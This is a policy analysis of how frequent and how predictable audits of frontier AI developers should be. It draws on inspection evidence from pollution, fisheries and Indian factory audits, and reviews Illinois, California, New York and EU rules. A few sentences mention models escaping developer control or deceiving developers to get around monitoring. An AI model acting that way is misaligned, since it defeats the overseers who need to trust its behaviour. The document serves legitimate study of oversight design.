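Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison of costs and benefits. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when:

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The chance of getting caught is the chance that an inspector comes during the violation, multiplied by the chance that the inspector notices it.

Suppose a developer has promised that its staff will review alerts about its internal AI agents, but it could save $100,000 a week by secretly stopping. If an auditor caught it, the developer would lose $8 million in fines and cancelled contracts. The auditor visits once a year, in a week picked at random, and always notices a lapse. The expected penalty for skipping the reviews in any given week is $8 million divided by 52, or about $154,000, so continuing them is cheaper. If the auditor notices only 60%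 of lapses, the expected penalty falls to about $92,000 and stopping becomes profitable. A second random visit each year would raise the expected penalty to about $185,000, making it unprofitable to stop.

If the auditor announces the week of the visit, the developer has no chance of getting caught in the other 51 weeks, so the expected penalty for those weeks is zero however large the fine. The developer can skip the reviews for 51 weeks, save $5.1 million, and run them properly while the auditor watches. Extra visits on known dates help little, because even monthly visits leave 40 weeks in which nobody will check.

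This result depends on the violation leaving no trace. If the alert system keeps a record the developer cannot alter, an auditor can still see the weeks in which nobody reviewed any alerts, even if the audit date was announced a year ahead. Surprise inspections are therefore most valuable where records are missing or easy to change.

### Polluters and the monitoring calendar

Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides good evidence about inspections on known dates. To save money, many official sites measure particle pollution on only one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days around these sites using 13 years of satellite readings, which do not depend on whether the ground monitor is running.

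Around sites that measured pollution one day in six, the air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The average gap was small, but it exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and it almost vanished when the same county's air had been good. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor was shut down. The incentive to look clean on monitored days explains this pattern much better than weather does.

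Local governments may have helped factories keep pollution readings low, because counties that break the limit face costly restrictions. Zou examined 346 cities and metropolitan areas and found that officials were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on monitoring days.

Measuring every day would remove the incentive to shift pollution to unmonitored days. Old EPA estimates put the cost of daily measurement at about $41,000 a year per site, against $21,000 for measuring one day in six. By those estimates, the part-time schedule saved about $12 million a year across roughly 600 sites, which seems small compared with the harm to public health if regulators misjudge which areas are safe.

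The EPA's Office of Inspector General later reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). Fine particle pollution was about 9% higher on average when certain sites on a one-day-in-three schedule were offline. About 36% of part-time sites had worse air when offline, and adjusting for this gap would have changed 18% of those sites from showing that their area met the standard to showing that it did not. The office did not accuse anyone at a particular site of cheating. It recommended that the EPA share the monitoring calendar only with the agencies and laboratories that need it, and the EPA did so.

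Daily monitoring has a weakness too. The EPA Office of Inspector General found a gap of about 4% at daily sites on days when they happened to be offline, and warned that local agencies could switch monitors off when they expected bad air. It therefore also recommended regularly comparing the monitors' readings with independent measurements. Continuous monitoring of an AI developer would need a similar safeguard if the developer can turn it off.

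### Surprise visits to fish stalls

The pollution studies compare days on an existing calendar. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial that tested surprise directly. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September while it reproduces. Government inspectors visited street markets and fined sellers who broke the ban. In some places they came on a predictable schedule, such as every Tuesday at ten, and in others they varied the timing. The researchers also varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week, and sent mystery shoppers who posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

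Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling illegal hake by 19 percentage points, relative to markets with no inspections. The estimated cut from predictable inspections was 6 points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant.

Weekly inspections reduced illegal sales by 16 points, and twice-weekly inspections reduced them by 7. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that extra visits are harmful, but it does not support assuming that more frequent inspections work better.

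Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think the sellers learned from each visit. Some hid the fish behind the stall, and others passed off fresh hake as frozen stock from August. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks. Sellers also moved their illegal trade to markets on their weekly circuit that inspectors did not visit. Inspections appeared to cut sales by 18 points when the researchers counted only fish on open display, but once they included hidden and frozen fish, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

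Their model of a seller's decision shows why hiding matters so much. Selling brings a gain v, and an inspector who finds the fish imposes a fine F. A seller who displays the fish openly will keep selling as long as the perceived chance of a visit is below v/F. Suppose that hiding the fish costs c and prevents a fine with probability g. Selling then remains worthwhile up to a chance of:

(v − c) / (F(1 − g))

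A seller who breaks the rules openly, gaining 10 and risking a fine of 40, stops once the chance of a visit passes 25%. If the seller can hide the violation at a cost of 2, and hiding works 60% of the time, the seller carries on until the chance reaches 50%. When sellers learn from a visit how to hide better, the next visit deters them less. The delay formula keeps the detection rate p the same from one audit to the next, but in the fish markets it probably fell.

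A developer's staff could similarly learn which documents an auditor opens and which questions the auditor asks. That is another reason for auditors to vary their methods, and a reason not to show developers the full list of checks in advance. The comparison is limited because the trial lasted a month and involved small traders, who had less to lose from a scandal than a large company does.

### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

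Surprise inspections do little good if the inspector has a reason to overlook violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons. Before a study of these audits, factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that they were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, though a proper audit would have cost many of them around 40,000, which suggests that some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

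Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 factories over two years. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter receiving 35,000.

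Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

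Auditors visited the factories no more often under the new rules, and factories in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, so they could still have run their filters harder on those days. The only surprise visits were the engineers' follow-ups, which were meant to check the auditors. The experiment therefore shows how much more honestly auditors can report without any change in how often they visit or how much warning factories get.

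The study does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can pay the auditor on the side. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. If the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, auditors have a reason to invent the numbers. According to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, the regulator later issued new guidelines based on the findings.

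*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the closest AI proposal to Gujarat's central fund. Under the plan, leading developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the outside assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels the paper cites. Assessors who work with a single company would also rotate after a set period.

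The Gujarat evidence supports the fund more clearly than the rotation. The old system already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off dishonest auditors, yet false reporting was widespread. The proposal also has no direct equivalent of the engineers who repeated the readings. Brundage and colleagues suggest something closer, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would need to redo some of the testing itself, since a review of paperwork would not have caught auditors in Gujarat who made up plausible numbers.

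### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

The regulator in Gujarat also carries out its own inspections, separate from the private audits. In an experiment described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), it doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers required the extra visits to be assigned at random within this group, so that inspectors could not choose factories they favoured or habitually suspected.

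Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When it chose which factories to visit, the regulator concentrated on those it expected to be dirty. It inspected half of all factories less than once a year, but might inspect the worst suspects ten times.

Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the regulator's choices and used the experiment to estimate its main quantities. In their simulations, inspections the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, so it is less certain than the experimental result. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which factories were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

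This is consistent with the Chilean trial, where unpredictability helped, because whom to inspect and when to arrive are separate decisions. An inspector can go where the risk is greatest and still arrive on a day nobody expects.

There are few frontier developers, so choosing which companies to visit matters less for an AI auditor than choosing which models, promises and teams to examine at each one. Giving every product the same attention would resemble the extra random inspections in Gujarat. Starting from incident reports, unusual logs or staff complaints would be closer to the regulator's own approach, and would also depend on how good those signals are.

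Together, the two Gujarat experiments suggest that who controls the auditors and how inspections are targeted matter more than how often inspections happen. Doubling the number of inspections achieved little when the extra ones were poorly targeted, while changing who hired, paid and checked the auditors achieved a lot with the same number of audits. A developer that offers quarterly audits by a firm it selects and can dismiss may be offering less oversight than one that accepts a yearly audit by a firm someone else appoints.

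### How four inspection systems set interval and warning

Regulators in established industries combine frequency and surprise in different ways. The table summarises the rules that have long governed four of them.

| What inspectors examine | Interval | Advance warning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting firms | Every year for firms that audit more than 100 public companies; at least every three years for smaller ones | Firms know that inspectors are coming but cannot influence which audits they select | Audit files should preserve the evidence, so a sample can reveal poor work after the event |
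| US nuclear power plants | Continuous, through inspectors who work at the plant | Staff may not announce an inspector's arrival or presence | Conditions change daily, and an accident could be severe |
| Nuclear material under international safeguards | Traditional targets of one month to one year, depending on the material | Often a day or a week; as little as two hours for some access on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Inspectors want to detect a diversion before a state could turn the material into a weapon |
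| US nursing homes | No more than 15 months apart, with an average of 12 months or less across each state | None | Managers could improve staffing and care for the day |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect accounting firms and set how often it must do so. The board can announce its visits because auditing standards require firms to complete their files soon after an audit and forbid them to discard anything later, but it keeps its choice of files secret. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which included altering past audit work after the firm received stolen information about forthcoming inspections. People risked their careers to learn which files the board would inspect, and the rules about preserving files did not stop them from altering the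 work.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules have required operators to give these inspectors the same access to the site as regular employees. Like the bank examiners whom Anthropic compares to its embedded evaluators, resident inspectors are already on site, so they can check a control room or a maintenance job without telling the operator which one they will visit that day.

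The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has the most explicit reasoning about inspection intervals. Its traditional target was to detect the loss of a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could make weapon components from it in days or weeks. The target was three months for spent reactor fuel, which needs reprocessing first, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

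The same reasoning could apply to AI. An auditor would estimate how long a company or a thief would need to turn a lapse into irreversible harm, and set the interval between audits shorter than that. That time may be only hours for the permissions that guard model weights, which would rule out periodic visits as the main protection. It may be months for a slow decline in how carefully managers review safety evidence. The IAEA's approach suits harm that arrives all at once, while the cost-based interval in the previous section suits harm that builds up gradually.

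Nursing home inspections can be predictable even when they are unannounced. Federal law forbids inspectors to warn a home and provides for a fine of up to $2,000 for anyone who does. But the law also requires an inspection at least every 15 months. If inspectors meet that deadline, the staff of a home last inspected 14 months ago know that they will arrive within weeks.

### The case for advance warning

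An inspector could avoid this problem by making a visit equally likely every week. A one-in-52 chance each week would average one visit a year, but it would also leave a 36% chance of no visit in a given year. Faults that nobody was hiding would last longer too. A fixed yearly visit comes six months after a problem starts, on average, while the random visit comes about a year after. Random timing adds about half the average interval between visits to the delay, whatever the chance that each visit detects the problem. It therefore makes sense when the main worry is that people will adjust to the schedule, while a regular date is better when the main worry is honest error.

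Advance notice also makes many audits better. The auditor may need to interview the engineer who designed a safeguard, who may be on holiday or handling an incident. The company may have to vet visitors, set up secure accounts and reserve computing power. A surprise visit serves no purpose if the auditor then spends three days waiting for a password. Auditors with scarce specialist skills also need to plan their year in advance.

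Some of the improvements companies make when warned of an inspection are worth having. A company that patches its servers the week before an audit has more secure servers afterwards. Even temporary improvements have some value. Zou found that polluters cut pollution on monitored days and did not simply shift it to other days, so the public breathed slightly cleaner air one day in six. The danger is that the auditor mistakes a temporary improvement for normal conditions and reports it that way to everyone else.

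Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors before an auditor publishes. Surprise inspections can be fair in this way, because a company can respond to findings after an unannounced visit too. But the auditor should collect and copy the evidence before the discussion starts.

### Which parts of an AI audit should be a surprise

Surprise inspections are most useful for checking things that a company can quickly change and change back, such as security controls. An auditor could ask on the spot for a list of everyone who can copy a model's weights, or check whether a contractor's account still works a week after the contractor left. With a month's warning, the company could remove excess permissions and restore them after the visit. Companies already let outside testers try to break into their systems, so such checks would not be entirely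 new to them.

Short notice also makes staff interviews more useful, because managers have less time to agree on an account or choose who speaks. The auditor can announce the week of the visit and choose the interviewees on the day. If the system preserves logs reliably, the auditor can announce the visit well in advance without disclosing which days and projects it will examine, as inspectors of accounting firms do. If staff can edit or delete the logs, the auditor needs to copy them at unpredictable times or receive them automatically.

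Surprise works less well when testing a model for dangerous abilities, because the evaluator needs a stable version of the model, often one without its usual refusals, along with enough computing power and someone at the company who can explain odd results. A surprise test under poor conditions would probably underestimate what the model can do, which would be a worse error than letting the company know the date. Evaluators can still keep the test questions secret so the developer cannot train the model to do well on them.

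A version of the mystery shopper would suit models already on sale. An evaluator could open an ordinary customer account without telling the company and repeat a few tests to see whether the public product behaves like the version they examined before release. This would cost little and require no access to the developer's offices. However, it could breach the company's terms of service, and the company might block the account. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose for good-faith safety research and auditing could reduce that risk.

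None of these small checks requires everything in AAL-4, the highest assurance level, for which Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections. An auditor at AAL-2 who picks a sample of logs on the day of the audit could not rule out deliberate deception, but would be more likely to catch a company that follows its rules only when it expects an inspection.

Even a well-designed surprise visit deters little if the penalty for getting caught is small. A fish seller in Chile faced a fine larger than the profit from a sale, and a factory in Gujarat could lose its electricity supply. An evaluator working under a voluntary contract usually cannot impose any penalty beyond publishing what happened, and only if the contract allows it. A developer could also refuse an unannounced visit. The contract should therefore specify which checks may come without warning and let the evaluator report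 a refusal publicly.

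## What do laws and codes require on frequency and notice?

Unlike a voluntary contract, a law can compel a developer to accept audits, set the interval between them and fine a company that refuses. Only one American law does this for frontier developers, and its audits do not begin until 2028. The European Union's Code of Practice ties outside evaluation to the release of new models, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Other laws mostly require developers to publish information or send it to officials, and let them decide whether an outsider checks it first.

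### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It is the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later.

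The requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company that already had a frontier model and first passed $500 million in revenue during 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, so its duty would start on 1 April.

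The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not specify the period each audit must cover. If a court took "annually" to mean once in each calendar year, a developer could hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, 23 months later. The 15-month limit for nursing homes would not allow a gap that long.

Even when audits are on time, the public can learn of a safety lapse more than a year after it starts. Suppose an auditor starts work on 1 March 2028 and delivers the report on 1 July. The developer then has 30 days to publish it. If the developer stops following one of its own safety rules on 2 July, and the next audit keeps to the same timetable, the auditor may find the lapse in the spring of 2029. But the public may not read about it until 31 July 2029, almost 13 months after it began. The Act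 does not require the auditor to alert anyone sooner.

#### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains most of the safety duties. From 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, protects its unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

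The company writes the framework itself, so a company that commits to little will have an easier audit. The auditor's report must describe whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the Act's text limits it to Section 10. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

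The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The Illinois General Assembly did not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that does other business with a developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, could audit that developer, or whether METR's free use of companies' models would disqualify it.

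The developer also chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. As in Gujarat before the reforms, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even though the fee may not depend on the result.

#### What the auditor may see

The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. It does not mention staff interviews or model access. An auditor could argue that it cannot judge compliance without them, but the Act does not specify who settles disagreements about what is reasonably necessary.

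For security, developers may require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises and may restrict copying, removing documents or even taking notes. Some of these precautions make sense for material that could help a thief. But an auditor without notes or copies will find it hard to compare this year's records with last year's, and cannot show what a document contained if someone has since changed it.

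A developer that fails to have the required audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Because the Act does not list denial of access as a separate violation, the Attorney General would probably have to argue that an audit without proper access was not the audit the Act requires.

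These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for the audit clause to apply, earns $1 million in less than a day. In the earlier deterrence example, a company could save $100,000 a week by secretly ceasing to review alerts. With one audit in a random week of the year, a $1 million fine makes the expected penalty about $19,000 a week, and a $3 million fine raises it to only about $58,000. Unless a court counted each week as a separate violation, the audit would deter the company only if it feared losing customers or a scandal.

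#### Who reads the report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

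The Act gives the state no explicit right to the full report, and DLA Piper also found no such right. Officials may request access, but the Act allows the developer to make the same redactions first. However, the Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to hold some. The Attorney General might obtain one in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the strongest evidence could be in the redacted passages.

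The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, which makes a later investigation possible. This also helps the next auditor, who is entitled to unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, which appears to include the previous audit report. The new auditor could therefore check whether the previous year's redactions were justified, much as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report, although the Act does not require this check.

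An auditor who discovers something alarming may owe the developer confidentiality, and the Act's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, not outside auditors. The auditor, like any member of the public, can report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but many serious compliance failures would not meet that definition.

### What Illinois developers must report between audits

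When certain things happen, the Act also requires reports, some to the public and some to the state, but none specifically to the auditor.

A developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. Anthropic's thirteen launches in a year might have required up to thirteen reports, if every model met the computing threshold, but only one audit. A developer must explain in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. An edit to a system prompt, like Anthropic's fix for Mythos 5, might well not count as substantial under the company's framework.

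If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Act doesn't require any warning beforehand, so a company could weaken a safeguard and wait up to 30 days to tell the public and its auditor.

The closest rule on reduced reporting covers models used inside the company. A large developer must send the state emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. It may instead specify "another reasonable schedule" if it notifies the agency and the Attorney General in writing. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the agency must agree to the alternative, although the Act's wording is ambiguous about exactly what needs agreement. A developer therefore cannot lawfully switch from quarterly to yearly summaries without notifying the state.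 But the Act does not set how far in advance the developer must give notice, or require it to send the auditor a copy.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government steals a company's weights, the company may not have to report it under this clause until someone gets hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

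Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the agency from 2027 and renew it every year, or sooner if the information changes materially. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois has no similar rule requiring developers to tell auditors when a model changes.

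### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of both. All three laws require large developers to publish a framework, issue a transparency report with each major model, and send officials incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

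Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Officials and the public can compare a developer's published promises with its published reports, but they may struggle to check whether either matches what staff do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

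New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to Levi and colleagues. California caps penalties at $1 million, even for repeat violations, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million. The reporting deadlines make no special provision for outside evaluators, so an evaluator may learn from the news about an incident that shows its recent evaluation missed something.

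### Audit clauses that lawmakers dropped

State legislators have been adding audit requirements to bills and dropping them for years. California's *SB 1047* would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

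An earlier version of SB 53, the successor to that bill, required a yearly outside audit starting in 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, shortly before they passed SB 53. New York's RAISE Act also included a yearly audit when it was introduced in early 2025, but not when the legislature passed it that June. Lawmakers in both states kept the duties to publish and report.

Illinois considered a faster schedule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which Representative Daniel Didech introduced in February 2025, would have required developers to publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days and undergo an audit at least once every calendar year. SB 315, for which Didech later became the chief House sponsor, keeps the yearly audit but replaces the public risk assessment with a quarterly summary that covers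 only internal use and goes confidentially to the state.

The calendar-year wording of Didech's first bill would also have allowed almost two years between audits. Requiring audits at intervals of "no more than 12 months" would have prevented that.

### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws about the auditors themselves. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the bill created a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The framework is voluntary for developers. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require any company to undergo an audit before developing or deploying an AI system.

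By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. It must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also create procedures for deciding when to suspend or end a designation, for instance after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. An IVO may charge market rates, but not a fee that depends on its findings.

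SB 813 requires each auditor (IVO) to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that includes any changes to its own funding or governance that bear on its independence. The first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation. An auditor that starts relying on a developer's money in January could therefore wait until its next annual report to tell the state. Developers have no matching duty to tell the IVO about changes in their models or in the access they allow.

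According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model at the time of an injury, though the injured person could have rebutted that presumption with evidence. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. The change gives developers less reason to hire an auditor, but it also reduces the risk that an outdated certificate protects a company after its model has changed.

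The second law, AB 1405, regulates who may sell AI audits required for compliance with state law. The state must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not offer or carry out these audits. Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law's rules, and must not audit a company if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An early version barred this for 12 months after the audit, while the final one bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

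Neither law sets an interval between audits. They may still affect Illinois, because developers there will need competent auditors and a California designation would be an easy credential to check. The timing is awkward, though, because Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day of the California agency's deadline for finishing its criteria, a year before the registry has to exist.

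### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Providers can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, and those that do not sign must show it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined.

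The Code's safety and security chapter ties outside evaluation to events. Before a signatory puts a new model on the European market, qualified independent evaluators must test it for the systemic risks, which include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory is exempt from using outside evaluators for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has gone through the full process. It is also exempt if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

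A developer could wrongly rely on either exemption. Before outsiders have tested a new model, the developer must judge whether it is similarly safe. The Code sets conditions for that judgement, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can question it, but a developer that has misread its own tests may still wrongly conclude that it can skip the outside check. The requirement to search early for specialists is important because they are scarce, and a developer that starts late could plausibly claim that none was free.

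The Code also calls for enough time to design, run and analyse the tests. It gives at least 20 business days as a sign of adequate time for most risks and methods, though this is guidance, not a fixed minimum. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, a fifth of that time.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. Closing an evaluator's account to punish a critical finding would appear to break this commitment, but closing it to save money or because a project had ended might not.

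#### Updates and deadlines in Europe

Signatories describe each model's risks and safeguards in a "Model Report" for the AI Office. They must update it whenever they have reason to believe their argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a change in how people use the model or a discovery that undermines the original tests. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This is stricter than the Illinois rule, which lets a company change its framework first and explain the change within 30 days.

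Signatories must also update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They must reassess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think it has become inadequate or staff no longer follow it.

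Signatories must give the AI Office a report on a new model by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report. Signatories must also give the office any updates to their reports and frameworks within five business days of approving them. The office receives these documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. It therefore sees more of what companies write about their own models than Illinois officials see of auditors' reports.

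Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. It must report the theft of model weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the Illinois definition would not cover such a theft.

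All these deadlines are for informing the AI Office. The Code does not give evaluators a right to be told when a developer later changes a model they tested, although the developer may need to hire an evaluator again if the change calls for new tests.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

There is no federal audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a pending House bill, and the "Great American AI Act" is still a discussion draft by two members of Congress, one from each party. According to DLA Piper, the draft would have the federal government license and supervise IVOs, which would audit the large developers that hire them. A Virginia law directs state officials to assess whether an IVO system would be feasible.

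The Illinois agency can designate a federal regime that developers may follow instead of the state's rules, including its yearly audit. Morrison Foerster points out that, unlike in California and New York, the federal regime would have to include independent audits. The Act requires these to be at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a federal law that only required companies to publish their policies would not release them from the Illinois audit.

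The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so an auditor whom a company dismisses or stops inviting cannot challenge this in court.

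The accord could still be useful if companies turn it into contracts. A promise to hire an external auditor becomes enforceable once the company and an auditor sign a contract that specifies dates, access and the right to publish. Without such terms, each company can decide how much auditing fulfils the promise.

### Views on the yearly interval

Anthropic and OpenAI both backed Illinois's yearly audit law, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). Their support suggests that large companies can accept a yearly check of their own rules, but it is weak evidence that a year is the right interval for everyone else, who would bear much of the harm from a developer's mistakes.

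Levi and colleagues, lawyers who advise the industry, count the audit among the most burdensome parts of the Act and suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial would also help the auditors, who will have to learn the job while auditing their first clients.

Malackowski and Malackowski object that Illinois requires audits by a profession that does not exist. The Act relies on "generally accepted auditing standards", which financial auditors have, but no comparable standards exist for checking a frontier developer's safety procedures. The fixed start date worsens the problem, because every company that already qualifies must hire an auditor in the same year. Requiring audits more often would increase demand before there were enough auditors to meet it.

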